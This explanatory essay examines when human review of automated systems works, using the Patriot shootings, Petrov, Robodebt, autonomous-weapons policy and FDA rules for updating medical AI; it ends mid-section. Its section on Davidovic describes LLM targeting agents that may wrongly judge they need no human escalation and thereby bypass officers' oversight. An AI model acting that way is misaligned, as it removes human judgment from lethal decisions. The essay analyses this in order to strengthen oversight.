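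Three senior officials must generally review and approve new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before the weapons enter service. Operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming objects are exempt from these reviews but must still allow appropriate human judgment. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews if there is an urgent military need.

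Two of the directive's provisions work as escalation triggers. If a weapon can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or get further input from an operator. If the department substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, mission, targets or operating environment, the weapon needs a new senior review. A change to the weapon's mandate therefore goes to people with more authority than the operator.

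The main criticism of the directive is that it never defines "appropriate". CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, notes that the phrase did not change when the department revised the 2012 version. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision a missed opportunity to clear up ambiguities, and the Arms Control Association also criticised the lack of a definition. Without one, much depends on the officials who review the weapons, and some weapons are exempt from review.

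As of late 2026, the directive's 2023 text may no longer be in force. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the department, now also called the Department of War, 90 days, until 3 September, to issue an update. It is unclear whether the department met that deadline. Crowell & Moring (2026), a law firm, thought the update could bring a major change in policy.

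*Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg story syndicated by NDTV, reports that in the targeting doctrine it revised in April, the Pentagon expects to move from systems in which a person initiates actions to ones in which AI initiates them and a person monitors. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both can be true, since the official was describing current practice, but the 2023 directive doesn't guarantee that this practice will continue.

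### The Patriot shootings of 2003

Patriot is a US system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies them by features such as speed and flight path. The crew sees each classification as a symbol on a screen. In one mode the crew must order each launch, and in another the system fires unless the crew stops it.

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq War, a British Tornado jet was returning to its base in Kuwait. A Patriot battery's software classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. The battery's crew saw the missile's symbol coming straight at them and had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, received no reply and fired. Both members of the Tornado's crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams,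 died.

The Ministry of Defence's Board of Inquiry, which reported in 2004, found several causes. The classification criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world and were not tailored to the threat from Iraq. The Tornado had not answered the query, probably because its equipment was faulty. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still in transit, so the crew lacked a full picture of the surrounding air traffic. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but gave them little practice in recognising false alarms. The Board thought that if the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the jet as it changed course.

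On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. This time the software had reported a ballistic missile. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready but did not mean to fire. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It judged the system a success against Iraq's ballistic missiles but found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed poorly and that units did not share enough information. It also concluded that Patriot's largely automatic operation, designed for heavy missile attacks, was poorly suited to this war. Patriot batteries engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000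 sorties. They also shot down two coalition aircraft, which accounted for 18% of their 11 engagements. When there are thousands of planes for every missile, a classifier that very rarely mistakes a plane for a missile can still be wrong in a large share of its missile warnings.

A person approved the shot at the Tornado but relied on the same radar track as the software. The agreement between person and software was therefore weak evidence that the classification was right, as it is when two language models share an error. The query was a separate check, but no reply could mean either an enemy missile or a friendly plane with broken equipment.

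Even a calm and careful crew might have fired. Suppose ten soldiers will die if the missile is real and the crew waits, and two aviators will die if the track is a friendly plane and the crew fires. Counting only those deaths, waiting is better when the chance that the track is friendly is above 10/12, about 83%. A crew trained to trust the software, with a minute to decide, is unlikely to become that sure the track is friendly. Officers planning the defence before the war had more time to work out how often such a warning would be false.

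### Bainbridge's argument

Twenty years before the shootings, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people so often struggle in this role. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), she argued that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator therefore gets the hardest cases but loses the practice that came from handling ordinary ones.

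Bainbridge was writing mainly about industrial plants, where an operator may have to take over when the automatic controls fail. Operators who rarely control the plant by hand become clumsy at it. They also need time to work out what the plant has been doing. She noted that operators in manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which an operator who has to take over suddenly can't do.

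Having a person watch the machine doesn't solve the problem either. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. If a computer uses more information than a person can and decides faster than the person can follow, the person cannot check its decisions as they happen. She also noted the irony that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice.

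The Patriot crews fit much of this description. They had very little time to spot a rare mistake by software they had learned to trust. But the British inquiry found gaps in the crew's training, which is different from skills fading through disuse. Approval fatigue isn't the explanation either, because the crew hadn't been clicking through hundreds of requests. More practice with false alarms might have helped, but it wouldn't have given them a view of the other aircraft.

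Bainbridge accepted that a person can't always have the final say. When a failure happens too fast for anyone to respond, she wrote, the system needs a reliable automatic response, however expensive. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the system.

### Petrov and the five missiles

The best-known case of a person overruling a weapons warning took place at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983. The satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, then reported four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, had to assess the warning and report to his superiors, who would advise the Soviet leadership. He told them it was a false alarm.

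He had several reasons, which he later described in interviews and to David Hoffman, who wrote *The Dead Hand* (2009). He expected a real first strike to involve far more than five missiles. The satellite system was new, and he didn't fully trust it. Operators saw no missiles in the satellites' visible-light images. Ground radar had not detected any either. This meant little at first, because real missiles would have taken several minutes to rise above the radar's horizon, but it became stronger evidence of a false alarm as the minutes passed. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for missile launches.

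Petrov had advantages that the Patriot crew lacked. He could compare the warning with other sensors, and the small number of missiles gave him a reason to doubt it even without them. He was also an engineer who normally worked on the warning system and took occasional shifts as duty officer, so he knew its weaknesses. By Bainbridge's reasoning, an operator needs that knowledge when the automation fails. After his report, his superiors could still have responded if radar had picked up the missiles, although they would have had less time.

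This case does not show that human review is reliable. Petrov told the BBC in 2013 that he had never been sure the alarm was false, and put the odds at 50–50. He also thought that his civilian training had mattered and that a colleague with a purely military background might have reported an attack, so the outcome may have depended partly on who was on duty.

One success is also weak evidence of how often duty officers catch false alarms. Even if they caught only one in 20, they would have a 5% chance of catching the first. People also remember Petrov because he was right, so his case is not a random sample of reviews. And since no country has yet launched a nuclear missile at another, an officer who dismissed every warning without looking would have a perfect record so far, but that record would not show how the officer would handle a real attack.

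### Commitments on nuclear weapons

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions. In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, the United States committed to keeping a human in the loop for all actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. Britain and France joined the United States in a similar statement that year. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia was not a party to either joint statement.

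Both the Biden–Xi statement and the 2022 commitments require a person to make the decision to use the weapons. The 2022 commitments also cover actions critical to informing that decision, which would include assessing a warning of an attack, as Petrov did. Under the Biden–Xi statement alone, a leader could make the final decision personally while relying on a warning that no person had checked.

One written US safeguard has since lapsed. In October 2024, a framework that accompanied Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from these nuclear steps. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum and its associated guidance in June 2026, and its public text doesn't mention nuclear weapons. But NSPM-11 also ordered new rules and a classified annex, and Congress had separately stated, in the defence act for 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle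 of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The lapse therefore doesn't show that the United States has abandoned human control. All of these are national policies or political promises, and other countries can't verify by inspection that a government keeps them.

### When AI has already sorted the evidence

The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A leader who approves a strike may know only what other people and machines have passed on. Davidovic (2026) argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* that a final human approval means little when AI agents have supplied that information. Her argument concerns agents built on large language models that combine data from drones, radar, intercepted messages and other sources.

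Suppose a commander tells such an agent that there may be a hostage in one of several trucks. The agent decides which sensors to consult, how to resolve conflicts between them, and whether to send a drone for another look. It breaks the commander's goal into smaller tasks and reorders them as the situation changes. It may also use earlier events to interpret new evidence. By the time it recommends a truck, the agent has made many choices that people or fixed rules would once have made.

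Davidovic then proposes a minimum standard: human judgment must be part of the explanation for why a particular target was hit. She compares the approving officer to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person because the police left out a solid alibi. The prosecutor made the final decision, but the police's selection of evidence is the main explanation for the mistake. Similarly, she argues, the agent's selection of evidence explains the strike better than the officer's approval does.

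The agent may also decide when to consult a person. Davidovic points out that even if the developers write rules for this, a language model may interpret them. If the agent then wrongly concludes that it has enough evidence, it won't escalate the case, and the officer won't know that the case needed human judgment.

She considers the objection that people exercise judgment earlier, when they design and test the system. She answers that an agent that keeps revising its plan can end up too far from anything the designers intended. She takes more seriously the suggestion that people could monitor the agents as they work. But the agents process so much data that the monitors would need another AI tool, which would also have to interpret the data. She leaves open whether supervising that second tool would be enough.

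The best reply to Davidovic is that a person can prevent harm without being the main explanation for what happens. Suppose agents propose 1,000 strikes, 50 of them on the wrong target, and the approving officers stop 15 of the 50. The agents' choices still explain nearly every strike that goes ahead, but the officers have prevented 15 strikes on the wrong target. Commanders also relied on other people to select and interpret evidence long before AI. Petrov hadn't processed the satellite signals himself, but he still rejected the conclusion drawn from them. Similarly, a prosecutor can ask the police whether a suspect has an alibi. If police hide one, the usual remedy is to require them to disclose it and leave the decision with the prosecutor.

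This reply works only if the officer has a way to discover what the agents got wrong. That could be a separate source of information, access to the evidence the agents discarded, or enough time to ask for more. An officer with none of these will catch almost none of the agents' errors, and Davidovic is then right to call the approval window-dressing. Her argument is also stronger on responsibility than on safety. Even if officers catch some errors, it is hard to blame an officer for missing one that they couldn't have detected from the evidence on the screen.

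In April, Davidovic acknowledged that it was unclear how far armed forces had got with such agents. In June, according to NDTV, the Pentagon announced that it was building a network of AI agents for uses including targeting, and its chief AI officer said human judgment would remain at the centre of every targeting decision. Whether it does will depend partly on what the agents show the people deciding. Some targeting experts suggest automatically comparing proposed targets with public sources such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person. This would be a disagreement trigger, and it would be useful if the targeting agents hadn't relied on the same map. Davidovic recommends adding safeguards that don't depend on a language model's interpretation, and testing the agents together with the people who will use them.

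### Putting people where they have time

The Patriot shootings suggest that some of the most valuable human decisions are made well before the decision to fire. Before the war, officers could have spent days deciding whether the classification criteria suited Iraq, how friendly aircraft should approach a battery, and what a crew without its communications equipment was allowed to shoot at. A good decision on any of these might have saved the Tornado without anyone having to catch the software's error in a minute.

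The Defense Science Board also wanted operators to have more control during the fighting, which seems to conflict with Bainbridge's advice to automate whatever people can't do in time. Both can be right in different conditions. When there are few enemy missiles and thousands of friendly planes, a crew should have to approve each shot and have enough information to know when to refuse. Under a heavy missile attack, automatic fire may be the only defence that works. A commander can choose between the two modes in advance and set the conditions for switching.

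An early decision can go out of date, though. Criteria that suit an empty sky become dangerous when friendly aircraft start using it, and the software may not indicate that anything has changed. Before a newly reviewed autonomous weapon enters service, Directive 3000.09 requires a system to monitor for changes in its surroundings, data and use. Military AI projects in general are less certain to be monitored. The US Government Accountability Office surveyed officials working on ten of them, including weapons and tools for identifying targets. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

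## Robodebt: an automated scheme whose task was changed

In Australia's Robodebt scheme, officials changed the automated system's task, whereas the Patriot software kept the same task while the aircraft around it changed. For years, the government had compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and used the mismatches to decide which files an officer should examine. In 2015 it began using the mismatches to raise debts, and from 2016 it did so largely without officers. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the debts unlawfully raised against about 433,000 people at no less than A$1.763 billion.

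Two departments shared responsibility. The Department of Human Services, now Services Australia, paid benefits and looked for overpayments. The Department of Social Services was in charge of the rules on who could claim what. After a change of government in 2022, an official inquiry, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), investigated both. The overview of its report, reproduced in barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), called the scheme "neither fair nor legal".

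### The checks before Robodebt

When tax records showed more income than a recipient had reported, the payments agency used to treat the mismatch as a reason to ask questions. Each year it picked about 20,000 files with the largest mismatches and the strongest signs of overpayment. A compliance officer read each file and contacted the recipient to check for a simple explanation. If there wasn't one, the officer required the employer to provide more detailed pay records. The agency decided whether to raise a debt only after these checks.

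A mismatch can easily be innocent, because tax records often cover a whole year while benefits depend on income in each fortnight. Somebody who works for half the year and claims benefits for the other half can report every dollar correctly and still have a mismatch. An innocent mismatch took up some of an officer's time under the old procedure, but could lead to a demand for money under Robodebt.

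### How averaging creates a debt

*Income averaging* means dividing a person's total pay evenly among the fortnights in a period, regardless of what they earned in each. Suppose a woman earns $13,000 between July and December, at $1,000 a fortnight, and claims no benefit. She then loses her job, earns nothing from January to June, and receives a benefit of $550 a fortnight. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. Averaging spreads the $13,000 over 26 fortnights, as if she had earned $500 in each.

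| Per fortnight | July–December | January–June |
|---|---|---|
| Actual income | $1,000 | $0 |
| Averaged income | $500 | $500 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $550 |
| Benefit due on actual income | none claimed | $550 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | none claimed | $350 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $200 |

Over 13 fortnights, the apparent debt is $2,600, although she owes nothing. The scheme could also add a 10% penalty, bringing the total to $2,860.

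Averaging gives the right answer if a person earns the same amount every fortnight. It would also have worked in this example if the employer had recorded the job's dates, but employers only had to state the financial year. People often claim benefits because their income has dropped, so the method was likely to fail for many recipients. Officers had used averaging before, but only in limited circumstances, and often after the recipient had agreed that the average matched their actual earnings.

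### Who had to prove the debt wrong

Under Robodebt, the payments agency no longer had to establish what someone had earned in each fortnight. It sent the recipient a letter giving the tax figure and told them to explain the difference online. If the recipient didn't give an explanation that the system accepted, the system averaged the figure and raised a debt.

Recipients had trouble meeting this demand. The scheme went back about five years, but the agency's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. Some employers had closed. Letters went to old addresses or to online accounts that people had stopped checking, and in the 2015 pilots only about 40% of recipients made contact. The agency left the compliance team's telephone number off the letters because the savings depended on keeping people away from staff.

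Replying could also make things worse. If the woman in the example logged on and truthfully confirmed that she had earned $13,000 that year, the system would average the figure without warning her. The debt notice wouldn't explain the calculation either.

In September 2016, the agency went from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Its officers had previously reviewed that many files in a year. According to the Royal Commission's overview, averaging had produced debts for 99,404 people by 27 January 2017, or 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

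### How the proposal reached Cabinet

LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful Robodebt Royal Commission findings* traces the idea to a payments agency minute of June 2014, which did not identify the law as an obstacle. That October, the agency described the idea to the policy department, which consulted its own lawyers. In November they advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law, which required the government to use actual fortnightly income. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong.

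There is no evidence that the legal advice reached the payments agency at the time, but the agency soon knew its conclusion. In February 2015, agency officials told ministers in a minute that, according to the policy department, the plan would need a change in the law. Scott Morrison, then Minister for Social Services and later prime minister, signed the minute on 20 February and agreed that the two departments should work on the necessary policy and legal changes.

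Eleven days later, the draft proposal for Cabinet said that no legislation was necessary and that the new approach would not change how the government assessed income. It did not mention averaging. The plan still involved 866,857 reviews, and the expected savings had fallen only from $1.2 billion to $1.1 billion. A Cabinet committee approved it on 25 March as part of a package, which was one of 51 budget proposals from the same portfolio.

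The Royal Commission, quoted by Beach, concluded that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled because he didn't ask why the policy department had apparently reversed its position. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) later examined whether he and five officials had engaged in corrupt conduct, a separate question from whether they did their jobs properly. It found that Mark Withnell, a senior official at the payments agency, had intentionally misled policy officials while the departments were preparing the proposal, but it found no corrupt conduct by Morrison.

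### The missed chance in 2017

By January 2017, newspapers had published many stories about people with demonstrably wrong debts. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, had written to the minister in December to explain what was wrong with averaging. The agency paused the online system to fix operational problems, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, began an inquiry that covered the scheme's legality.

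The policy department then obtained a second opinion from one of its own lawyers, who advised that the agency could rely on averaged income "as a last resort" if a recipient had been given a chance to provide information and hadn't. The lawyer cited no legislation or court decision in support. In a confidential chapter that the National Anti-Corruption Commission has since quoted, the Royal Commission said pressure on the lawyer had influenced the advice.

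When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials also handed over the 2014 opinion. They said the payments agency had since changed the proposal to let people correct the tax figures, but the original proposal had already included that step. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary of the policy department, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. It also found too little admissible evidence to refer her or Withnell for prosecution, and no corrupt conduct by the other three officials.

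In April 2017, the Ombudsman decided that the system complied with the law, and the agency resumed it. It ran until November 2019, shortly after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of the averaging were unlawful. If the government had abandoned averaging in January 2017, it could have spared up to about three-quarters of the 433,000 people. That share would be somewhat smaller if many of the others had received their debts under the manual versions used before the online system.

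### Refunds and settlements

The government recovered about $751 million from about 381,000 people by cutting their current benefits, taking their tax refunds and using debt collectors. In 2020, it reduced to zero every debt based wholly or partly on averaging, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission Overview of Final Report* (2024), and Morrison, by then prime minister, apologised.

Recipients brought a class action in November 2019. The Federal Court approved a $112 million settlement in June 2021. The Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes this sum as interest for certain group members, including legal costs. The court also declared debt decisions invalid if they relied only on averaged tax data, as Level 27 Chambers' *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* explains.

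The Royal Commission then released thousands of documents, many of which the class action's lawyers had never seen. Two recipients tried to reopen the settlement, arguing that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or hadn't cared whether it was. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay up to $548.5 million more, and Beach approved the deal in June 2026.

| Part of the new settlement | Maximum |
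|---|---|
| Compensation | $475 million |
| Running the compensation scheme | $60 million |
| Legal costs | $13.5 million |

A company that helped pay for the case receives $35 million of the compensation. Recipients who had paid unlawful debts can take a fixed $1,750 without proving any further loss, unless a corrected calculation showed that they owed at least as much as the agency had taken. People excluded for that reason, and those who never paid, can get $1,000 if they show that the debt caused them a loss. Anyone in these groups can instead ask for an individual assessment, which could bring much more, but the money may not arrive until July 2028.

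Claimants had to register, and about 116,000 did. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set a deadline of 6 March 2026, though Beach later accepted people who had registered by 15 May. One objector complained that many vulnerable people wouldn't realise they had to do anything, a problem that had already occurred with the original letters.

The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts total redress at about $2.4 billion. That figure includes all the cancelled debts, and the government had never collected about $1 billion of those, so the cash paid to recipients is much lower. The scheme still lost money. Before the second settlement, AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) put the cost to the government at $565 million, although the original budget package was supposed to save $1.7 billion.

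### Which trigger would have worked?

The old procedure resembled a disagreement trigger, because an officer investigated when tax records and the recipient's reports showed different incomes. Robodebt settled the difference in favour of the tax figure unless the recipient could show otherwise. No second reviewer checked the result. A second program using the same averaging rule would always have agreed with the first, and a quality check that tested only whether the software had followed its rule would have found nothing wrong.

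Recipients could disagree, but silence counted as acceptance, so the people least able to respond were the least likely to trigger a review. The same weakness limits any right to contest an automated decision, including the rights in European law. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal, which rejected averaging in many cases, but the payments agency kept using it for everyone else.

An irreversibility trigger would probably not have flagged the debts either, because a government can refund money, as this one eventually did. The average debt was about $4,000, which looks minor next to a missile strike or a deleted database. But some of the harm to recipients could not be reversed. The inquiry found that the scheme had caused at least three known suicides, according to TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims*, and the new settlement includes compensation for people who developed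 a psychiatric illness after a death to which a Robodebt had contributed. An official looking at one debt for a few thousand dollars would have had no reason to expect this.

Putting an officer back into each case wouldn't necessarily have helped. In 2015, before the online system existed, staff at the payments agency handled the cases manually but still relied on the tax figure if the recipient didn't respond. An officer who followed those instructions correctly would have raised the same false debt against the woman in the example.

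A review of the change itself could have prevented all the wrongful debts, because they came from one decision about what counted as proof. If a thorough legal review costs $500,000 and the only loss counted is the $751 million that the government recovered, a reviewer who stops every unlawful change is worth the cost when the chance that the change is unlawful exceeds about one in 1,500. For a reviewer who stops only one unlawful change in ten, the threshold is about one in 150. The policy department's own lawyers had already raised doubts, so the real chance was far higher. By comparison, having officers check 433,000 debts at $100 each would have cost about $43 million.

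This trigger works only if somebody recognises the change as a mandate revision. The Cabinet proposal said that the assessment of income would not change, so a rule that relied on officials to declare a revision would have missed it. But the agency also planned to go from about 20,000 reviews a year to 866,857 in total, remove officers from most of them, and make recipients disprove a debt that officers had previously had to prove. These signs were harder to hide, and any of them should have led to an outside review. Not every update needs that much scrutiny, and regulators of medical software can approve some planned changes in advance, but shifting the burden of proof is not routine.

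### A reviewer who can refuse

People were involved in the change from the start, and in 2014 lawyers noticed the error and advised against averaging. Their advice did not stop the change, so their catch rate for this decision was zero.

The lawyers worked for a department whose minister wanted savings, and they could not hold up the proposal. Cabinet could, but the document it received left out the averaging and the legal doubts. The Ombudsman was independent of both departments but relied on them to tell it what had happened. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records the commissioner's dismay that the Ombudsman, the tribunal, the information commissioner and the office that coordinates government legal work had all failed to hinder the scheme.

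By early 2017, the policy department had two conflicting legal opinions about the rule itself. A lawyer outside both departments should have settled the disagreement before the payments agency sent any more letters. The Solicitor-General could have done so, but that advice came more than two years later.

A lawyer's veto over a policy that ministers had chosen need not have been undemocratic, since the government could still have asked Parliament to change the law. The Royal Commission expected a retrospective change to people's benefits to meet opposition in Parliament and from the public. If so, an independent reviewer would have sent the decision to the people entitled to make it. A reviewer with a veto will sometimes delay lawful changes too, which is a real drawback, but here a delay would have done little harm compared with the scheme itself.

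The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that any legal advice on the question go to ministers with the proposal. The proposal should also say whether the Australian Government Solicitor, the government's central legal service, has reviewed that advice and agrees. To protect lawyers' independence, the inquiry wanted the Government Solicitor on the panels that choose the two departments' chief lawyers. It also proposed that officials be required to finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they hadn't, which would make it harder to leave unwelcome advice unfinished. It recommended giving the Ombudsman stronger powers to obtain information and placing a legal duty on departments to help.

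The Australian Government's *Government response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle. The National Anti-Corruption Commission says that departments have since carried out the recommendations on budget proposals and the Ombudsman, and that these should be enough to prevent the kind of corrupt conduct it found. However, Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the more powerful structural causes of such schemes.

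The budget recommendations would have made the 2015 proposal much harder to disguise, because ministers would have seen the legal advice. But the recommendations don't give the Government Solicitor a veto. A proposal could go to Cabinet with a statement that the Solicitor disagreed with the advice supporting it, and ministers who wanted the savings could approve it anyway.

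## Medical software: which updates need a new review

The officials behind Robodebt judged for themselves whether their change needed outside approval. In the United States, medical software companies also judge first whether an update needs a new review, but their regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), has given them detailed rules for deciding.

FDA authorises a product for a stated use after reviewing tests of one version. As the Congressional Research Service explains in *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), this system is built for products that stay largely the same after authorisation, and significant changes generally need another submission. It works better for a scalpel than for an AI model whose developer keeps collecting data. FDA has authorised about 1,450 products that use AI, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology.

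Suppose a company retrains software that looks for cancer, and the new version would find five more cancers a month. A six-month review would delay diagnosis for 30 patients. But if nobody reviews the updates, a later version may do worse for some patients, or do a different job from the one the FDA examined. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* raises this concern about algorithms that keep learning after release.

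Companies generally avoid the second problem by locking the model after authorisation, but a locked model can still perform worse when hospitals buy new scanners or see different patients. The breast-screening model that Kelly and colleagues tested, for example, needed new thresholds for newer images.

### How a change control plan works

A *predetermined change control plan* lets a company get approval for some updates in advance. The company describes the changes it expects to make and the tests each one must pass. FDA reviews the plan with the product, and the company can then make those changes without a new submission. Plans are optional, as FDA staff told manufacturers in a webinar on the *Final Guidance* (2025).

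Congress gave the plans a legal basis in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Most AI products reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which the company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale (the predicate). Under the U.S. Code's *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, FDA may clear a plan for such a product only if the product is safe and effective without the changes and would remain substantially equivalent to the predicate.

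FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025). It has the same three-part structure as the December 2024 version, which described each part in detail.

The first part of a plan describes the modifications. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the company can test. These may include retraining the model to improve its measured performance, accepting images from another make of scanner, or improving results for a subgroup of the patients already covered. The company also states how often it expects to update the product, whether every hospital will get the same version, and whether updates will install automatically. FDA will consider automatic updates but suggests firm limits on them.

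The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. The test data should generally come from different sites than the training data, and developers must not have access to it while they build the model. The company sets the pass marks in advance. If a new version fails, the company records the failure and doesn't release the change, although it can test again if it traces the failure to something unrelated to the plan. The protocol also covers how the company will tell users about an update and monitor the product afterwards.

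The third part is the impact assessment. For each change, the company weighs the benefits and risks and compares the changed product with the original. It also explains how one change could affect another and describes the combined effect of all of them.

### Inside and outside the plan

A change falls under the plan only if the plan describes it and the company follows the protocol when making it. If so, the company records the change in its own files and releases it. Otherwise, FDA's ordinary rules apply, and the company will usually need a new submission, because plans cover only changes significant enough to have needed one anyway. Minor updates don't need a submission with or without a plan. If a company departs from its plan, the product generally becomes illegal to sell, and FDA can seek its seizure or a court order.

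FDA illustrated the boundary with invented products, four of which appear here.

| Product | Change inside its plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Software that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Works with more X-ray machines | Also looks for collapsed lungs |
| Skin-lesion software for family doctors | Runs on phones with a good enough camera | Gives its analysis directly to patients |
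| Alarm software for intensive care | Raises fewer false alarms | Claims to predict a crisis before it starts |
| Software that suggests ventilator settings | Improves settings for one subgroup of patients | Makes the same improvement but tests it against a different standard |

In the intensive-care example, the company retrains the model to detect crises better and finds that the model can now also predict them. The company can't advertise this ability without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The ventilator company's plan does cover its improvement, but the company couldn't carry out the test it had promised.

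The law requires every change in a plan to stay within the product's *intended use*, which is its general purpose, such as helping radiologists find breast cancer. The product's *indications for use* are narrower and name the condition and the patients. FDA believes a plan should generally not change these either, because it is hard to judge in advance whether a product will be safe in a new use. It allows exceptions, such as naming another device the product can work with.

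The product's mandate includes its intended use, so a trigger based on how much of the software has changed would send the wrong updates for review. It would miss a new sentence on the label that changes what the product is for, and it would flag retraining that alters every number inside the model but leaves its purpose the same.

The plan is also part of the mandate, since it gives the company permission to make changes. If a company could lower its own pass marks, the plan would protect nobody. The FDA expects most changes to a plan to need a new submission, as the law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) also reports in its summary of the August 2025 guidance.

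### An example: software that reads mammograms

Suppose FDA has authorised software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, for use with two makes of X-ray machine and in women without breast implants. A radiologist reads every mammogram with the marks visible, and the software has a sensitivity of 90%. Its plan lets the company add other machines of a similar type. After retraining the software, the company must be reasonably sure that sensitivity on the new machine is at least 85%, and must show that specificity is no lower and that results on the old machines are no worse.

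The company retrains the model and tests it on images of 400 cancers from a third make of machine. The retrained model finds 360 of them, or 90%. Allowing for chance, the true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 87%, so this result passes. If the other results are also good enough, the company updates the label, tells users and releases the new version without asking FDA. If the company had tested only 100 cancers and found 90, the true sensitivity could plausibly have been as low as 83%, and the update would have failed.

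Next, the company wants to offer the software to women with implants. The earlier tests included none of these women, so they did not measure how well the software would work for them. Because the authorised use excludes these women, the company would probably need a new submission. The original authorisation already covers women with dense breasts, so the plan could have included retraining to improve results for this group. If it didn't, a claim of better performance for them would need a submission, as FDA concluded in a similar example involving ultrasound images of children's shoulders.

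Finally, the company proposes that radiologists no longer look at mammograms the software doesn't mark. The model stays the same, but its errors now matter more. If 100,000 women attend and 600 have cancer, the software misses 60. If a radiologist would have found half of those, removing the radiologist doubles the missed cancers from 30 to 60. FDA's examples don't include this exact change, but the skin-lesion version for patients is close. The software would be making a decision it previously only helped with, so this is very likely a change in intended use that no plan could authorise.

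### Where companies and FDA must use judgment

Many real cases will be less clear than the examples above. FDA's guidance isn't binding, and FDA weighs the benefits and risks of each product, so it may accept a change in one product's plan and reject the same change in another's. If a company believes a slight departure from its protocol is insignificant, FDA strongly encourages it to discuss the departure with the agency first, and offers a procedure for getting advice before a submission.

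The company is also the first to decide whether a change fits the plan, and it has a financial reason to say yes. Its written records make that decision easier to check later, and a wrong decision can make the product illegal to sell. But no outside reviewer sees the decision before the update reaches patients. A specific plan helps because "add machines with at least this resolution" leaves less to interpret than "improve compatibility".

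### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act will similarly require a new conformity assessment, which checks that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a *substantial modification* once its duties for high-risk systems apply. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it either affects compliance with those requirements or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider specified in advance and recorded in the technical documentation do not count as substantial.

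For the mammogram software, adding a third machine could therefore go ahead without a new assessment if the provider had planned for it. Using the software to send women home without a radiologist reading their mammograms would change its intended purpose and raise questions under the Act's separate human oversight duties.

*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* identifies two uncertainties. The Act doesn't specify how much detail a provider must give about future changes, so a vague description might allow more changes than the assessor realised. Medical products also fall under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has no directly equivalent concept and handles changes mainly through quality systems and outside assessors called notified bodies. A company may therefore have to apply two different tests to the same update.

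The same article presents the US plans as the most developed model to draw on. In 2023, the FDA and its counterparts in Canada and the UK also published joint principles, under which planned changes must be clearly defined and verifiable. Neither the US plans nor the joint principles establish how much detail an EU assessor will accept.

### How many products have plans

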